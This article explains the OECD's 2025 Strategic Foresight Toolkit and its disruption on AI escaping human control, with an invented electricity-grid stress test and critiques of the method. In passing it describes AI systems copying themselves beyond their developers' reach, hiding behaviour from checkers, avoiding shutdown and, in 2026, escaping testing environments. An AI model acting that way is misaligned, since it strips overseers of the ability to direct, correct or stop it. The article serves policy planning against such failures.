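# The OECD Strategic Foresight Toolkit and its disruption of AI escaping human control

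## What the toolkit is and where it came from

The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* (2025) is a guide that helps governments and other organisations check whether their long-term plans would hold up if the world changed sharply. It describes 25 such changes, all set between 2030 and 2050, and gives a five-step procedure for testing a plan against them. The changes range from extreme warming to a breakdown of international co-operation, and one concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that people no longer control.

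The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body based in Paris. Its members are mostly wealthy democracies, and it collects statistics, compares national policies and gives advice. Its Strategic Foresight Unit is part of the office of the Secretary-General, who heads the organisation. The Unit promotes long-term thinking in the OECD's other departments (OECD, 2021) and runs the Government Foresight Community, a worldwide network of officials who do similar work in their own governments and institutions.

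The toolkit is not binding, so a ministry can ignore the AI disruption without breaking any commitment. The Secretary-General is responsible for the toolkit, and according to a notice in its opening pages, its opinions do not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries. The inclusion of the AI disruption therefore does not mean that any government has endorsed it.

### The basic terms

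Strategic foresight is the structured exploration of several possible futures to make better decisions now. Cass-Beggs, Markle and colleagues, writing as members of the Unit during the COVID-19 pandemic, trace the OECD's futures work back to the 1960s. They explain that practitioners today scan for new developments, build alternative scenarios and then design strategies that could work in many of them. Practitioners do this to avoid "poor decisions based on unquestioned assumptions about the future".

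Suppose, for example, that a town plans to build a secondary school. The plan rests on an unwritten assumption that teenagers will keep attending lessons in person, five days a week, for the next thirty years.

A disruption is a hypothetical development, pushed to a plausible extreme, that would change the setting for the plan. Here it might be a nationwide move to online lessons. A scenario is a short description of a possible future, built from one or more disruptions. It might describe the town in 2045, when lessons have moved online and half the residents have retired. In a stress test, the council works out how its plan would perform in that town. A school with fixed classrooms would stand half empty, while one with movable walls could also house a clinic. The council's broader aim is systemic resilience, which is the ability of a system to anticipate, absorb, recover from and adapt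 to shocks of any origin, including ones the council never thought of.

The toolkit's stress test is a workshop discussion, so the quality of its results depends on the participants' judgement. Engineers, by contrast, often use the term for a calculation, such as simulating random failures in a digital copy of a power grid and recording which parts break.

### Why test a plan against imagined shocks

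The OECD set out its reasoning in a report on climate policy, *Net Zero+*, which came out on 16 May 2023 according to RegFollower, a news site on regulation. One chapter, the OECD's *Systemic resilience*, assumes that shocks are inevitable, have large consequences and begin in places nobody can predict. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic both grew from local trouble that spread quickly through connected systems. Ordinary risk management tries to foresee particular dangers and limit the damage, so it does not fully cover dangers that nobody foresaw. Resilience also includes recovery, in which a system returns to its earlier state after a shock, and adaptation, in which it changes in response so that the next shock does less harm.

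Governments can respond to a shock by spending enormous sums afterwards, as they did with bank bailouts and pandemic furlough schemes, or they can build systems in advance that can shift their own resources and cope. The OECD accepts that rescues are sometimes necessary but considers them very expensive and notes that they can leave a country weaker. Austerity after the financial crisis deprived health services of money that would have helped them prepare for a pandemic. Better-prepared hospitals would have reduced the need for widespread lockdowns and the government payments that went with them.

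Preparation costs money too, and the chapter uses Texas to show what can happen when a system saves on it. In early 2021, cold weather and soaring demand brought the state's electricity grid close to collapse, at considerable human cost. The OECD traces the failure to several choices that made sense if efficiency was the only aim:

- Texas lacked connections to the grids of other states. This kept its system clear of federal oversight, but it also limited the power that Texas could import when demand surged.
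- The market paid power plants for the electricity they produced and paid nothing for capacity that stood ready, so owners had little reason to prepare for a surge.
- Low prices pushed producers to put off protecting their equipment against winter weather.
- Those who tested the grid's ability to withstand shocks left out unlikely events with severe effects, and they relied largely on past climate data.

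The OECD calls Texas an outlier, since electricity systems elsewhere must hold reserves by law, but it finds the same trade-off throughout modern economies, where spare capacity looks wasteful until it is needed. Foresight is most directly useful for the last fault on the list, because planners who have only looked at old weather records can consider an unprecedented freeze in a workshop. The other three faults concern who pays for spare capacity and who supervises the grid, questions that a stress test can raise but cannot settle.

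The toolkit names 25 disruptions, which is in some tension with the reasoning that nobody can predict where shocks will come from. The OECD treats the list as a starting point. Workshop participants consider how several disruptions might occur at once and interact, then plan for the combined result. A weakness that appears under several very different disruptions is worth fixing whichever of them occurs, and even if none does.

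### The climate toolkit

The 2025 toolkit grew out of an earlier, narrower one, *Strategic Foresight for Successful Net-Zero Transitions*, which was meant to help governments and organisations test their plans for cutting greenhouse gas emissions to net zero. Such plans affect almost every part of an economy, so surprises in almost any area could disrupt them.

Work on this net-zero toolkit was under way by October 2021. The Unit had drawn up an incomplete first list of disruptions from its own research and from talks with partners inside the OECD and at the European Environment Agency. It then used two sessions of the Government Foresight Community's annual meeting to improve the list, with nearly 200 practitioners taking part online.

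The OECD report on that meeting sets out seven of the early disruptions. Each entry begins with an uncertainty, states what planners usually assume about it, describes a disruption that would overturn the assumption and lists some consequences. In the entry on carbon capture, planners assume that the world must drastically reduce its carbon dioxide emissions. In the disruption, the industry reaches the International Energy Agency's (IEA) 2050 targets for capture volumes 15 years early. This would help the climate, but according to the entry it could also make high-emission growth more acceptable in emerging economies, leading to more deforestation and species loss. Disruptions need not be disasters. The OECD had in mind broad changes in the setting for policy, rather than single events, and these changes might arrive suddenly or build up over years.

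By the time *Net Zero+* appeared, the net-zero toolkit had the structure that its successor would keep. It had a five-step process and 25 disruptions in six domains: environment, green tech, technology, social, geopolitics and economy. The OECD also released disruptions from the toolkit as short illustrated cards. *Green Tech Failure*, for example, describes a world in which batteries, clean aviation and carbon capture fall short of expectations through the 2020s and 2030s. The card explains that this matters because almost half of the emissions cuts by 2050 in the IEA's net-zero roadmap depend on technology that was still at the demonstration or prototype stage. Another card, *Divided World*, deals with tension between superpowers and points out that the IEA's pathway explicitly assumes an unprecedented level of co-operation between governments.

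### What changed in 2025

The new edition kept the number of disruptions, the period from 2030 to 2050 and the five steps, but the OECD widened the range of plans that users can test. The climate tool was for net-zero strategies, while its successor is for public policy in general and is intended for policymakers, public administrators and foresight practitioners. In 2021 the Unit wanted to reduce the risk of misguided investments and counterproductive efforts, and the OECD gives nearly the same aim in the 2025 preface without tying it to climate.

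The two sets of disruptions also overlap considerably. The table lists themes from the 2025 toolkit, taken from a summary of the OECD publication at the Analysis & Policy Observatory, an Australian policy library. The themes are not the disruptions' exact titles, and they cover most but not all of the 25. The table sets them beside earlier OECD foresight work on similar subjects. Besides the two cards already described, this earlier work includes *Hothouse Earth*, on climate tipping points; *Conspiracy Chaos*, on misinformation that paralyses democracies; *Wellbeing economies*, on governments that put quality of life first; *Regional conflicts*; and *Multitrack World*, on the fragmentation of the global order.

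| Domain | Themes in the 2025 toolkit | Earlier OECD foresight on similar ground |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Climate change, global warming, extreme weather | *Hothouse Earth* |
| Green tech | Behavioural impacts, carbon capture | *Green Tech Failure*; carbon capture breakthroughs (2021 list) |
| Technology | AI, biotechnology, economic impacts of digitalisation, virtual worlds | *Virtual Worlds* (a scenario for 2035) |
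| Social | Misinformation and disinformation, Indigenous reimagining, green radicalisation | *Conspiracy Chaos* |
| Economy | Well-being economies, spending on climate action, cryptocurrency | *Wellbeing economies* |
| Geopolitics | Tech titans, regional conflicts and military spending, the fall of global co-operation, the reversal of globalisation, rising authoritarianism | *Regional conflicts*; *Divided World*; *Multitrack World*; rising authoritarianism (2021 list) |

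The overlap suggests that the OECD adapted its climate list rather than starting afresh. The card *Transparent Environment*, about precise, real-time monitoring of emissions, has no obvious match among the themes in the table. Only eight of the original 25 cards are named here, so the comparison is better evidence of what the OECD kept than of what it added or dropped. The climate origin is still visible, since carbon capture, green radicalisation and climate spending are prominent for a tool that is now supposed to suit a pensions ministry as well as an energy ministry.

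The OECD publication is 174 pages long and has three main components: the method, background research on the disruptions, and guides for the people who run the workshops. It also includes case studies. For each disruption, it describes emerging trends and possible impacts, and gives policy options for the near and long term. The licence lets anyone reuse and adapt the material if they credit the OECD.

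The OECD says it chose the 25 disruptions through extensive research, expert consultations and workshops. The 2023 chapter gives slightly more detail about the climate list, for which the Unit consulted the OECD's own subject experts, academics and the Government Foresight Community. Both lists rest on informed judgement, which is a reasonable way to collect developments that serious people consider possible but does not measure how likely each one is.

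The OECD calls the disruptions hypothetical developments, "not predictions". They are meant to expose assumptions that a plan could not survive without, which they can do even if the events never happen. Cass-Beggs and colleagues similarly described their own scenarios as a small fraction of the possible futures and a form of rehearsal. Some of the OECD's disruptions were no longer purely hypothetical, however. The 2023 chapter notes that the war in Ukraine was already an example of the regional conflict on its list. A reader can infer from the AI disruption's inclusion that the OECD and its advisers found the idea plausible enough to plan around, but not that they thought it probable, or more probable than the disruption about cryptocurrency.

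### When AI entered the picture

The Unit's interest in uncontrolled AI is older than either toolkit. The report by Cass-Beggs and colleagues presents three scenarios for 2035, and its survey of trends lists "unaligned artificial intelligence", meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, as an emerging threat to humanity's survival. Its four authors doubted that the international institutions built after the Second World War could guard against this threat. One of them, Dexter Docherty, also led the net-zero project, according to his OECD speaker profile.

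The subject came up again at the October 2021 meeting, in a keynote panel on risks to the whole of humanity that included the philosopher Toby Ord. The meeting report lists artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) among the dangers that were no longer science fiction and deserved policymakers' attention. The report is a summary of discussion and does not state an OECD position. None of the seven disruptions in the same document is about AI. The nearest is human augmentation, in which drugs and brain-computer interfaces raise people's mental abilities. The Unit described the list as incomplete, so AI's absence from it proves little.

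By 2023 the OECD's climate foresight work also covered AI. The chapter in *Net Zero+* reports lessons from trial workshops, and one of its imagined futures is a world that uses AI very successfully against climate change. The harms in that world include job losses, invasive surveillance by authoritarian states and "incomprehensible behaviours among black box algorithms" that run complex social systems. The OECD advised governments to make sure that mechanisms for AI safety and controllability keep pace with the technology.

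The concern about control therefore dates to 2023 at the latest. The 25 disruptions of that year may still not have included one in which AI escapes human control, because people who cannot understand an algorithm may be able to switch it off. In 2023 the OECD wanted controllable AI so that governments could trust it with key infrastructure and other work critical to climate goals. The 2025 toolkit instead treats AI as a disruption in its own right, and users can test a plan for hospitals, defence or schools against it as readily as one for emissions.

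## What the toolkit says about AI escaping human control

AI escaping human control is one of the toolkit's technology disruptions, alongside others on biotechnology, digitalisation and virtual worlds. The OECD's public abstract does not describe the scenario or name any of its policy options. The toolkit's references and the OECD's other writing on AI give a fair idea of the thinking behind the scenario.

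The cards from the climate toolkit show how the OECD builds such a scenario. Each card has a title, a one-line summary and a short description of a world in which the change has already happened, followed by a paragraph on present-day trends and something that remains unclear. In the misinformation card, for example, the OECD leaves open whether current countermeasures will keep up with new developments in AI and virtual reality. A single card has little room to explain how the world got from today's trends to the extreme. This matters more for AI than for most of the other subjects, because experts disagree about whether today's trends could lead to AI escaping human control at all.

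### The evidence behind the disruption

The toolkit has more than 300 numbered references, roughly in the order the text cites them. Sixteen of these, numbers 156 to 171, are about AI. The references just before them cover cyberattacks and digital security, and those just after cover virtual reality. The Analysis & Policy Observatory's summary of the OECD publication lists the technology themes in the same order, from biotechnology through digitalisation and AI to virtual worlds. The sixteen references therefore very probably belong to the AI disruption. Nine are the OECD's own publications or web pages, with one paper appearing twice, and none of the sixteen is later than 2024.

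Two of the references are public warnings from 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence signed by researchers and company heads, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. The two documents are good evidence that many well-informed people were worried, but neither makes a detailed case that loss of control will happen.

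Among the sixteen references, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the most direct test of whether AI could escape human control. Outside testers examined whether early versions of the model could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help, and found them ineffective at these tasks. That result is for a model that several newer generations have since replaced.

Other references concern rules and promises:

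- The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, as revised in 2024, calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm.
- The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.
- A United Nations General Assembly resolution of 2024 encourages countries to develop AI safely, but does not bind them.
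- In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below thresholds set in advance.

All of these measures work only if someone can still intervene. A ministry that lists them as its safeguards has explained how it hopes to avoid the disruption, but it still has to work out what to do if they fail.

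The remaining references cover generative AI policy, the effects of AI on jobs and skills, and OECD tools for classifying AI systems and tracking incidents. One is a 2024 article in *Science* on how much language models could affect work in the United States. The disruption therefore seems to cover economic effects as well as safety. The two are closely connected because a government that had handed much of its work to AI would find it harder to switch the systems off.

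### What the OECD was hearing from experts

The Strategic Foresight Unit and the OECD's AI Unit had also asked a small group of leading technologists about future developments in AI and their risks, in a closed session described in workshop notes (OECD, 2023). The session was part of a project on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It was meant to inform OECD work on AI policy, global co-operation and critical risks in general, so it may have influenced the toolkit without being designed for it.

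The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) reported that many experts doubted whether developers could keep increasingly general AI systems safe and aligned with human values. It called strategic foresight exercises critical to understanding AI's possible long-term effects, so the OECD was recommending the toolkit's general method for AI about two years before publishing the toolkit.

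For the policy options, the nearest published guide is a separate report from November 2024, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. It sets out ten policy priorities, which include:

- clearer liability rules, so that it is easier to establish who must pay for harm
- "red lines", which are limits that AI developers and users must not cross
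- investment in AI safety
- adequate procedures for managing risk.

These priorities come from a different publication, and the toolkit's options may differ. The priorities are mostly preventive. Liability rules, for example, give a company a reason to be careful before an accident and help victims afterwards, but they do not help an official regain control of a system that has stopped responding.

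### What it means to lose control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. These abilities can fail separately. Suppose a health ministry uses an AI system to allocate hospital beds. If the system meets its waiting-time target by turning away the sickest patients, the ministry has failed to direct it. If engineers cannot find out why it does this, they cannot reliably correct it. If the hospitals have dismissed the staff who used to allocate beds by hand, the ministry cannot stop the system without causing chaos.

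The AI in this example need not be more intelligent than people or resist them. The OECD's 2023 trial workshops produced a similar future, in which people could not understand the algorithms that ran complex social systems. The word "escape" suggests something more dramatic, such as a system that copies itself to computers its developer cannot reach or hides its behaviour from the people checking it. A workshop group should decide early which kind of case it is discussing, because better documentation and a reserve of trained staff would help with the bed system but would do little against a system that is evading its developer.

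Lawmakers have taken up the term as well. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that it appears in California's Senate Bill 53, in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. Some leading AI companies also use it in their safety policies. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wanted a definition precise enough to act on, so it reviewed the literature and graded loss of control by how severe an event is and how long it lasts.

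The lowest degree in *The Loss of Control Playbook* is *deviation*, which covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall short of the economic threshold US agencies use to identify events of national importance. *Bounded* loss of control is above this threshold, but the damage still has limits. *Strict* loss of control is the most severe and lasting degree.

The grades deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control do not come from the OECD, so matching them to the toolkit takes some inference. Bounded loss of control fits best because the harm is national or international and hard to reverse, but ministries still exist and have choices to make. A deviation, such as a faulty system that causes problems at one agency for a month, would be too small, since the OECD defines a disruption as something that changes the setting for policy as a whole. Strict loss of control,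 at its worst, could leave no functioning government to carry out a plan, so testing a pension or transport strategy against it would be of little use.

This reading is less useful for extinction, which belongs at the strict end of the scale and most alarmed many of the people who signed the 2023 statement. A stress test can help a government cope with a world where AI systems are doing serious damage, but it is much less suited to extinction, where prevention is the only useful policy.

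### Whether the period from 2030 to 2050 makes sense

The toolkit's period for this disruption may be too early. In 2024 the OECD reported that some experts argued humans could lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its outputs could not be aligned with human preferences. It added that the plausibility and potential nature of AGI were disputed. If AGI is impossible or a very long way off, so are the most dramatic versions of the disruption.

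A ministry could lose control of AI without AGI, though, even of something as limited as the bed-allocation system, and the OECD noted in 2024 that many future risks do not depend on AGI. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (Hobbs, 2026), a more recent OECD paper, also treats systems that broadly surpass human capabilities by 2030 as one plausible outcome.

The period is reasonable for a disruption that affects a whole society, because organisations take years to become dependent on a technology and plans for hospitals or power grids run for decades. However, control could fail before 2030. A ministry buying AI systems in 2026 is already making choices that affect how easily it can replace them later.

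### Other disruptions that involve AI

AI also appears in several of the toolkit's other disruptions, where it mostly gives people new abilities and the danger comes from how they use them.

The misinformation card, *Conspiracy Chaos*, is the clearest example. The OECD imagines persuasive falsehoods becoming so common that rational public debate is almost impossible. Deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio) and language-processing software greatly increase the amount of false material and improve its quality, until it overwhelms democracies' protections. Opponents of net-zero policies use the technology in their campaigns. These campaigners control the software, so a government can try to identify them, cut off their money or answer their claims. With an AI that nobody controls, there may be no campaigner to find. The 2025 toolkit's references on misinformation include works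 on deepfakes and ChatGPT, so AI probably plays much the same role there.

The OECD's *Tech Titans* card describes a world in which a few global technology companies provide almost everything, from shopping and social life to health monitoring. They also supply critical infrastructure for education and security. The data they collect gives them an advantage in innovation, and governments can no longer block their mergers. A small number of executives end up with enormous power over most of society.

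The card does not mention AI, but the 2025 references on company power include an OECD paper on AI and competition and a 2023 White House document on AI safety. A ministry that depends on a company's AI might find *Tech Titans* and loss of control hard to tell apart, because in both cases it cannot direct or stop the system itself. But in *Tech Titans* the company's executives can still do so, and the ministry could bargain with them, regulate them or take them to court. Competition policy is a sensible long-term response to that scenario. Breaking up a company would not restore control over a system that its own engineers could not stop, and might make matters worse if it scattered the people who understood the system best.

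The virtual worlds disruption seems to be mainly about how people spend their time. Its references cover virtual reality in physical therapy, religious services in virtual reality and the European Commission's plans for shared virtual environments. AI could supply the places and characters in such worlds and make the worlds attractive enough to draw people away from ordinary life. This might trouble a government a great deal, but the operator could still change the environment or close it down.

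The digitalisation disruption is more closely connected to loss of control. Its references include the SolarWinds hack, the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, and a French hospital that suspended operations in 2022 after a cyberattack. People carried out these attacks, and AI could help others carry out more of them. The hospital case also shows how dependent an institution can become on its computers. A hospital that cannot treat patients when its systems go down cannot safely turn them off either, even when it has good reason to.

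## How the five-step process tests a strategy against the AI disruption

The five-step process should expose this kind of dependence before a plan is carried out. In its summary of the toolkit, the OECD lists four activities: challenging assumptions, creating scenarios, stress-testing strategies and developing actionable plans. Its 2023 account of the net-zero version adds a fifth, exploring how disruptions could occur together and interact. The five steps below put these activities in the order a group would need them. The order and headings are a reconstruction, so the toolkit may divide the work differently.

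Foresight practitioners run the sessions using the facilitation guides, and the other participants can come from any level of government and from varied backgrounds. In 2023, the OECD saw this mix as an advantage because it lets people discuss subjects that departments usually handle separately.

A British government worksheet, *Policy Stress-testing*, illustrates how one workshop in a longer exercise might run. The facilitator spends five minutes on the aims and agenda, then introduces the scenarios. Participants consider the policy options, test them against every scenario and discuss the implications, working in groups at flip charts. The OECD's process begins earlier, with the assumptions behind the plan.

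### An illustration: AI agents on the electricity grid

The country, plan and figures in this example are invented. A government plans to let AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, balance its electricity grid by 2035. Balancing means keeping supply equal to demand second by second. If the two differ too much, equipment shuts down to prevent damage and a blackout can spread. The agents would decide which power stations to run, when to charge batteries and which factories to pay to use less electricity. The energy ministry expects lower bills and a grid that can use more wind and solar power.

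The plan has four measures:

- The agents balance the whole country's grid as a single system.
- A control-room team of 20, down from 200, can override them.
- One technology company supplies and maintains the agents under a 15-year contract.
- Hospitals and waterworks get microgrids, which are small local networks that can run on their own batteries if the national grid fails.

### Step 1: Challenging assumptions

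The ministry invites the officials who wrote the plan and people it would affect, such as grid controllers, hospital managers and emergency planners. They start with the plan and look for its assumptions.

*Instant Scenarios*, from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), describes a useful way to prepare. Two OPSI staff members mapped their own organisation and its objectives, then the partners and decision-makers it dealt with, and finally wider factors such as elections and cybersecurity. A similar map for the grid would start with the size of the control-room team, which the government chooses, then the supplier, a partner it can bargain with, and finally the general progress of AI, which is largely outside its control.

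A hospital manager asks what would happen if the agents made a serious mistake. The officials answer that staff can always override the agents. Nobody has written this assumption down, yet the decision to keep only 20 controllers depends on it.

The group can record the assumption as a question with the planners' usual answer beside it, as in the OECD's 2021 climate list. Here the question is whether staff will be able to take back control at any time, and the plan assumes they will.

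The group then works out what an override requires. Controllers must notice the fault in time and be able to send commands without going through the agents. They must still know how to balance the grid by hand, and there must be enough of them to do it. After several years of mostly watching screens, a team of 20 could be too out of practice and too small to do this, even if the override button worked. The group finishes this step with a list of assumptions and puts the override at the top because so much of the plan depends on it.

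### Step 2: Exploring disruptions

The same group now reads through the 25 disruptions and the research behind them, looking for any that would break the assumptions on its list. The AI disruption is an obvious choice because it removes the override. The group also picks *Tech Titans* because the plan relies on one company for 15 years. On that card, the OECD left open whether today's largest technology companies would keep growing, stop growing or be replaced. For the test, the group assumes they keep growing.

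The two disruptions are worse together than apart. If the agents were out of control but the market was competitive, the ministry might bring in another supplier. If the supplier was dominant but still controlled its agents, the ministry could negotiate. If both disruptions occurred, the ministry would have no other supplier to turn to, and its current one could not deliver what it wanted.

The group should also note helpful effects, because the OECD expects disruptions to bring opportunities as well as challenges. For instance, a very large supplier might repair ordinary faults faster than a small one. The group takes the chosen pair and its notes on how the two interact into the next step.

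### Step 3: Creating a scenario

A few participants turn the notes into a short description, which the rest of the group checks for plausibility:

It is 2041. Three companies provide most of the country's digital services. One of them, which bought its last serious competitor in 2038, runs the agents on the grid, in the ports and in hospital supply. During a cold January, the grid agents begin to hold back battery power and cut off industrial districts, and neither the controllers nor the company's engineers can explain why. Each correction works for only a few days. The engineers advise against switching the agents off because nobody has balanced the grid by hand since 2036.

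The description leaves out what the government does next. The OPSI staff kept their own organisation separate from its surroundings to test how they would act in a world they had not expected or chosen. If the writers included a successful emergency response, they would be assuming the result of the test.

### Step 4: Stress-testing the strategy

The whole group, including the controllers, now scores each measure twice, first for the future the ministry expects and then for the scenario. In this illustration, a 5 means the measure does its job well and a 1 means it fails.

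| Measure | Expected future | Scenario | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents balance the whole grid | 5 | 1 | One fault affects the entire country |
| Team of 20 can override | 4 | 1 | Too few people, and out of practice |
| Single 15-year supplier | 4 | 1 | No other company can take over |
| Microgrids for hospitals and waterworks | 4 | 3 | They run, but their software comes from the same company |

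The plan looks good in the expected future, so a conventional review might approve it. The reasons in the last column matter more than the exact numbers. The least obvious result is for the microgrids, which were meant to be independent of the national grid but share a supplier with it.

A ministry that wanted more detail could use the resilience matrix, a scoring method the OECD described in 2023. Assessors score a system in four domains (physical, informational, cognitive and social) at each of four stages (preparing for a shock, absorbing it, recovering and adapting). The override would score well in the physical domain because the button exists, but badly in the cognitive domain because staff have lost the skill to use it. With only a single overall score, the ministry could miss that difference and might spend money on improving the button instead of retraining staff.

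Some questions require engineering analysis. A workshop cannot establish how long 20 people could keep the grid stable by hand, but a simulation on a digital copy of the grid could give a reasonable estimate. The OECD outlined an approach that starts with quick discussion of scenarios and essential functions, moves on to the matrix and stress tests, and ends with detailed study of how particular components are connected. Workshops cost less than simulations, so they can be used first to find out which simulations are worth running.

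### Step 5: Developing the plan

Officials with budgets and authority need to attend the last step because they will have to carry out the changes. They revise each measure, name an owner and agree on a trigger, an observable event that obliges the owner to act.

| Change to the plan | Owner | Trigger and action |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents for each region, introduced one region at a time | Grid operator | If staff cannot explain a major decision by an agent within a day, expansion stops |
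| 120 trained controllers and two drills a year with the agents disconnected | Head of the control room | If a region fails a drill, people run it until it passes |
| Two suppliers on five-year contracts | Procurement agency | If one supplier tries to buy the other, the agency looks for a third |
| Microgrid software from a separate company | Health and water authorities | If the control room reports that an override has failed, the microgrids disconnect from the grid |

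Triggers are useful because officials agree on them before they are under pressure. A minister during a cold winter would have strong reasons to wait another week before returning a region to manual control. A rule agreed years earlier would make that delay harder to justify.

Employing six times as many controllers will reduce the savings that attracted the ministry, and regional agents may balance the grid less efficiently than a national system. But the larger team would also help after a cyberattack or an ordinary software failure, so its value does not depend on this one scenario.

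The second supplier is less certain to help. In a world of *Tech Titans*, the government might be unable to block the merger, and there might be no third company to approach. The OECD advised in 2023 that places where concentrated power was unavoidable should set up transparent ways to negotiate with the most powerful companies. The ministry could do this while it still has a contract to offer.

The group should then test the revised plan against the same scenario and at least one very different one, such as a regional war. Otherwise the plan may suit only one scenario.

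### Planning without probabilities

The group asks whether the plan would work if the agents stopped obeying, and none of these steps requires an estimate of how likely that is.

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, defend this way of planning for AI policy in general. Their post, which gives their own views rather than the OECD's, appeared on the OECD's AI policy site on 4 December, after AI agents from several leading companies had escaped their testing environments. They distinguish risk, which people assess by likelihood and severity, from uncertainty, where people cannot reliably estimate one or both. Many emerging AI dangers involve uncertainty because historical evidence is limited, the models change quickly, and a model's behaviour in tests does not always predict its behaviour in use.

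Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the evidence may arrive too late to prevent harm. Meanwhile, the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Régis and colleagues' guide, written with support from the Montreal research institute Mila, recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and preserving the capacity to adapt. The revised grid plan does all three. Trained controllers make the country less vulnerable, regional agents limit how far a fault can spread, and shorter contracts make it easier to change course.

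*Regulating artificial intelligence in a world of uncertainty*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the stronger claim that risk management suits older, rule-based AI but not generative AI, which adapts continually and produces endless variety. This seems to go too far. Human drivers are also varied and adaptable, yet insurers price their accident risk well because they have data from millions of accidents. The lack of data is a better reason to avoid precise probabilities for loss of control.

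In practice, too, a workshop that had to agree on a probability first might never get to the grid. *AI safety*, a briefing for the British Parliament (Rough, 2026), reports continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

A finance ministry could still object that, without probabilities, it cannot rank the 25 disruptions or decide how much of its one budget to spend on each. This objection is an inference from how the method works, not a published criticism of the toolkit, but it is a serious one. The process also involves some judgement about likelihood, because a group choosing one of the 300 possible pairs of disruptions is probably influenced by what its members find believable.

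The best reply, also an inference, is that a government can often make a sensible decision without a precise probability. A measure is worth its cost if

*p × L > C*

where *p* is the yearly chance of an event in which the measure would help, *L* is the loss it would then prevent and *C* is its yearly cost. Suppose the extra controllers and drills cost €20 million a year and would prevent €5 billion of damage in a long failure of the agents. The measure breaks even when *p* is 0.4%, or one failure in 250 years. Officials only have to judge whether the true figure is higher or lower than that. They should count every event in which manual control would help, including cyberattacks, so the AI disruption alone need not reach 0.4%.

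This works well when a measure costs little compared with the damage it would prevent. It helps less when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, or when several expensive measures compete for the same money. For those decisions, a government needs numbers from other sources.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would at least give officials a better estimate of the potential losses.

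To judge likelihood, they could use crowd forecasting, which pools many people's estimates. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* includes it in its method as one of several ways to detect early signs of danger. The method also includes cross-impact analysis, which examines how one development would affect others and could help a group choose among the 300 pairs. The OECD does not present the method as a way to set budgets, but a government could use forecasts to rank the weaknesses its stress tests had found. The objection is therefore right about budgets, but stress tests are still useful for finding weaknesses.

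### Ready-made disruptions

The list of 25 disruptions saves a great deal of work, but a group that starts from it may do less of its own thinking. The OPSI staff raised a similar concern when writing about AI-generated scenarios. They used a chatbot to produce in minutes what would normally take weeks of research, workshops and review, and were pleased to have scenarios for meetings that would otherwise have had none. But they also believed that scenarios made by people had a unique value where creating them encouraged reflection and engagement.

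The grid example suggests that the danger is greatest when a group skips the first step. The assumption about the override came from a hospital manager's question about the plan, and no list of global disruptions would have included the size of one country's control-room team. A group that went straight to the AI disruption might have discussed dangerous machines without questioning the staffing figure.

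The toolkit's ready-made research also goes out of date. Its references on AI stop in 2024, so a group that relied on them would miss the escapes of 2026. A facilitator can reduce both problems by asking participants to write down their own disruptions before they see the OECD's, and by adding recent evidence on AI.

*The Futures Toolkit*, from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), lets users choose more of the method themselves. It offers 12 tools and suggests ways to combine them for different purposes. This gives an experienced team more freedom, but a ministry with only an afternoon to spend would probably make more progress with the OECD's list.

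### When nobody is able to respond

Another criticism inferred from the method is that a stress test assumes someone will be able to carry out the revised plan. Every trigger in the grid plan needs an owner who hears about the event, has the authority to act and can reach the people who must help. In the scenario the same company runs agents in the ports and in hospital supply, so the owners might face several emergencies at once. The control room might also be unable to tell hospitals to disconnect, because telephone networks need electricity.

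A group can partly deal with this by treating the government's ability to respond as another assumption to challenge in the first step. The ministry might then give the control room a radio link with its own power supply, or let hospitals disconnect without waiting for permission. These measures suit bounded loss of control, the middle degree in *The Loss of Control Playbook*.

They would be of no use against human extinction. An OECD note, *Strategic Foresight* (2019), describes back-casting, a technique that fits this case better. A group imagines a desirable or undesirable future and works backwards to find the steps that governments should take or avoid. Here the group would ask which decisions over the next few years could make a permanent loss of control possible. The energy ministry could contribute a little, for example by refusing to give any agent sole control of the power supply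 to the data centres it runs on. But most of the important decisions would belong to AI developers and the governments that regulate them.

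## Who has used the toolkit, and what the OECD has done on AI futures since

Five government partners around the world piloted the toolkit, according to the Analysis & Policy Observatory's summary of the OECD publication. The summary reports that the toolkit enabled governments and organisations to carry out rigorous foresight processes that make their long-term strategies more resilient. It does not identify the partners, the strategies they tested, the disruptions they chose, what they changed afterwards or who judged the result.

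The OECD's own page for the toolkit mentions case studies but no pilots. Some of the five may appear in the case studies, but neither page connects the two.

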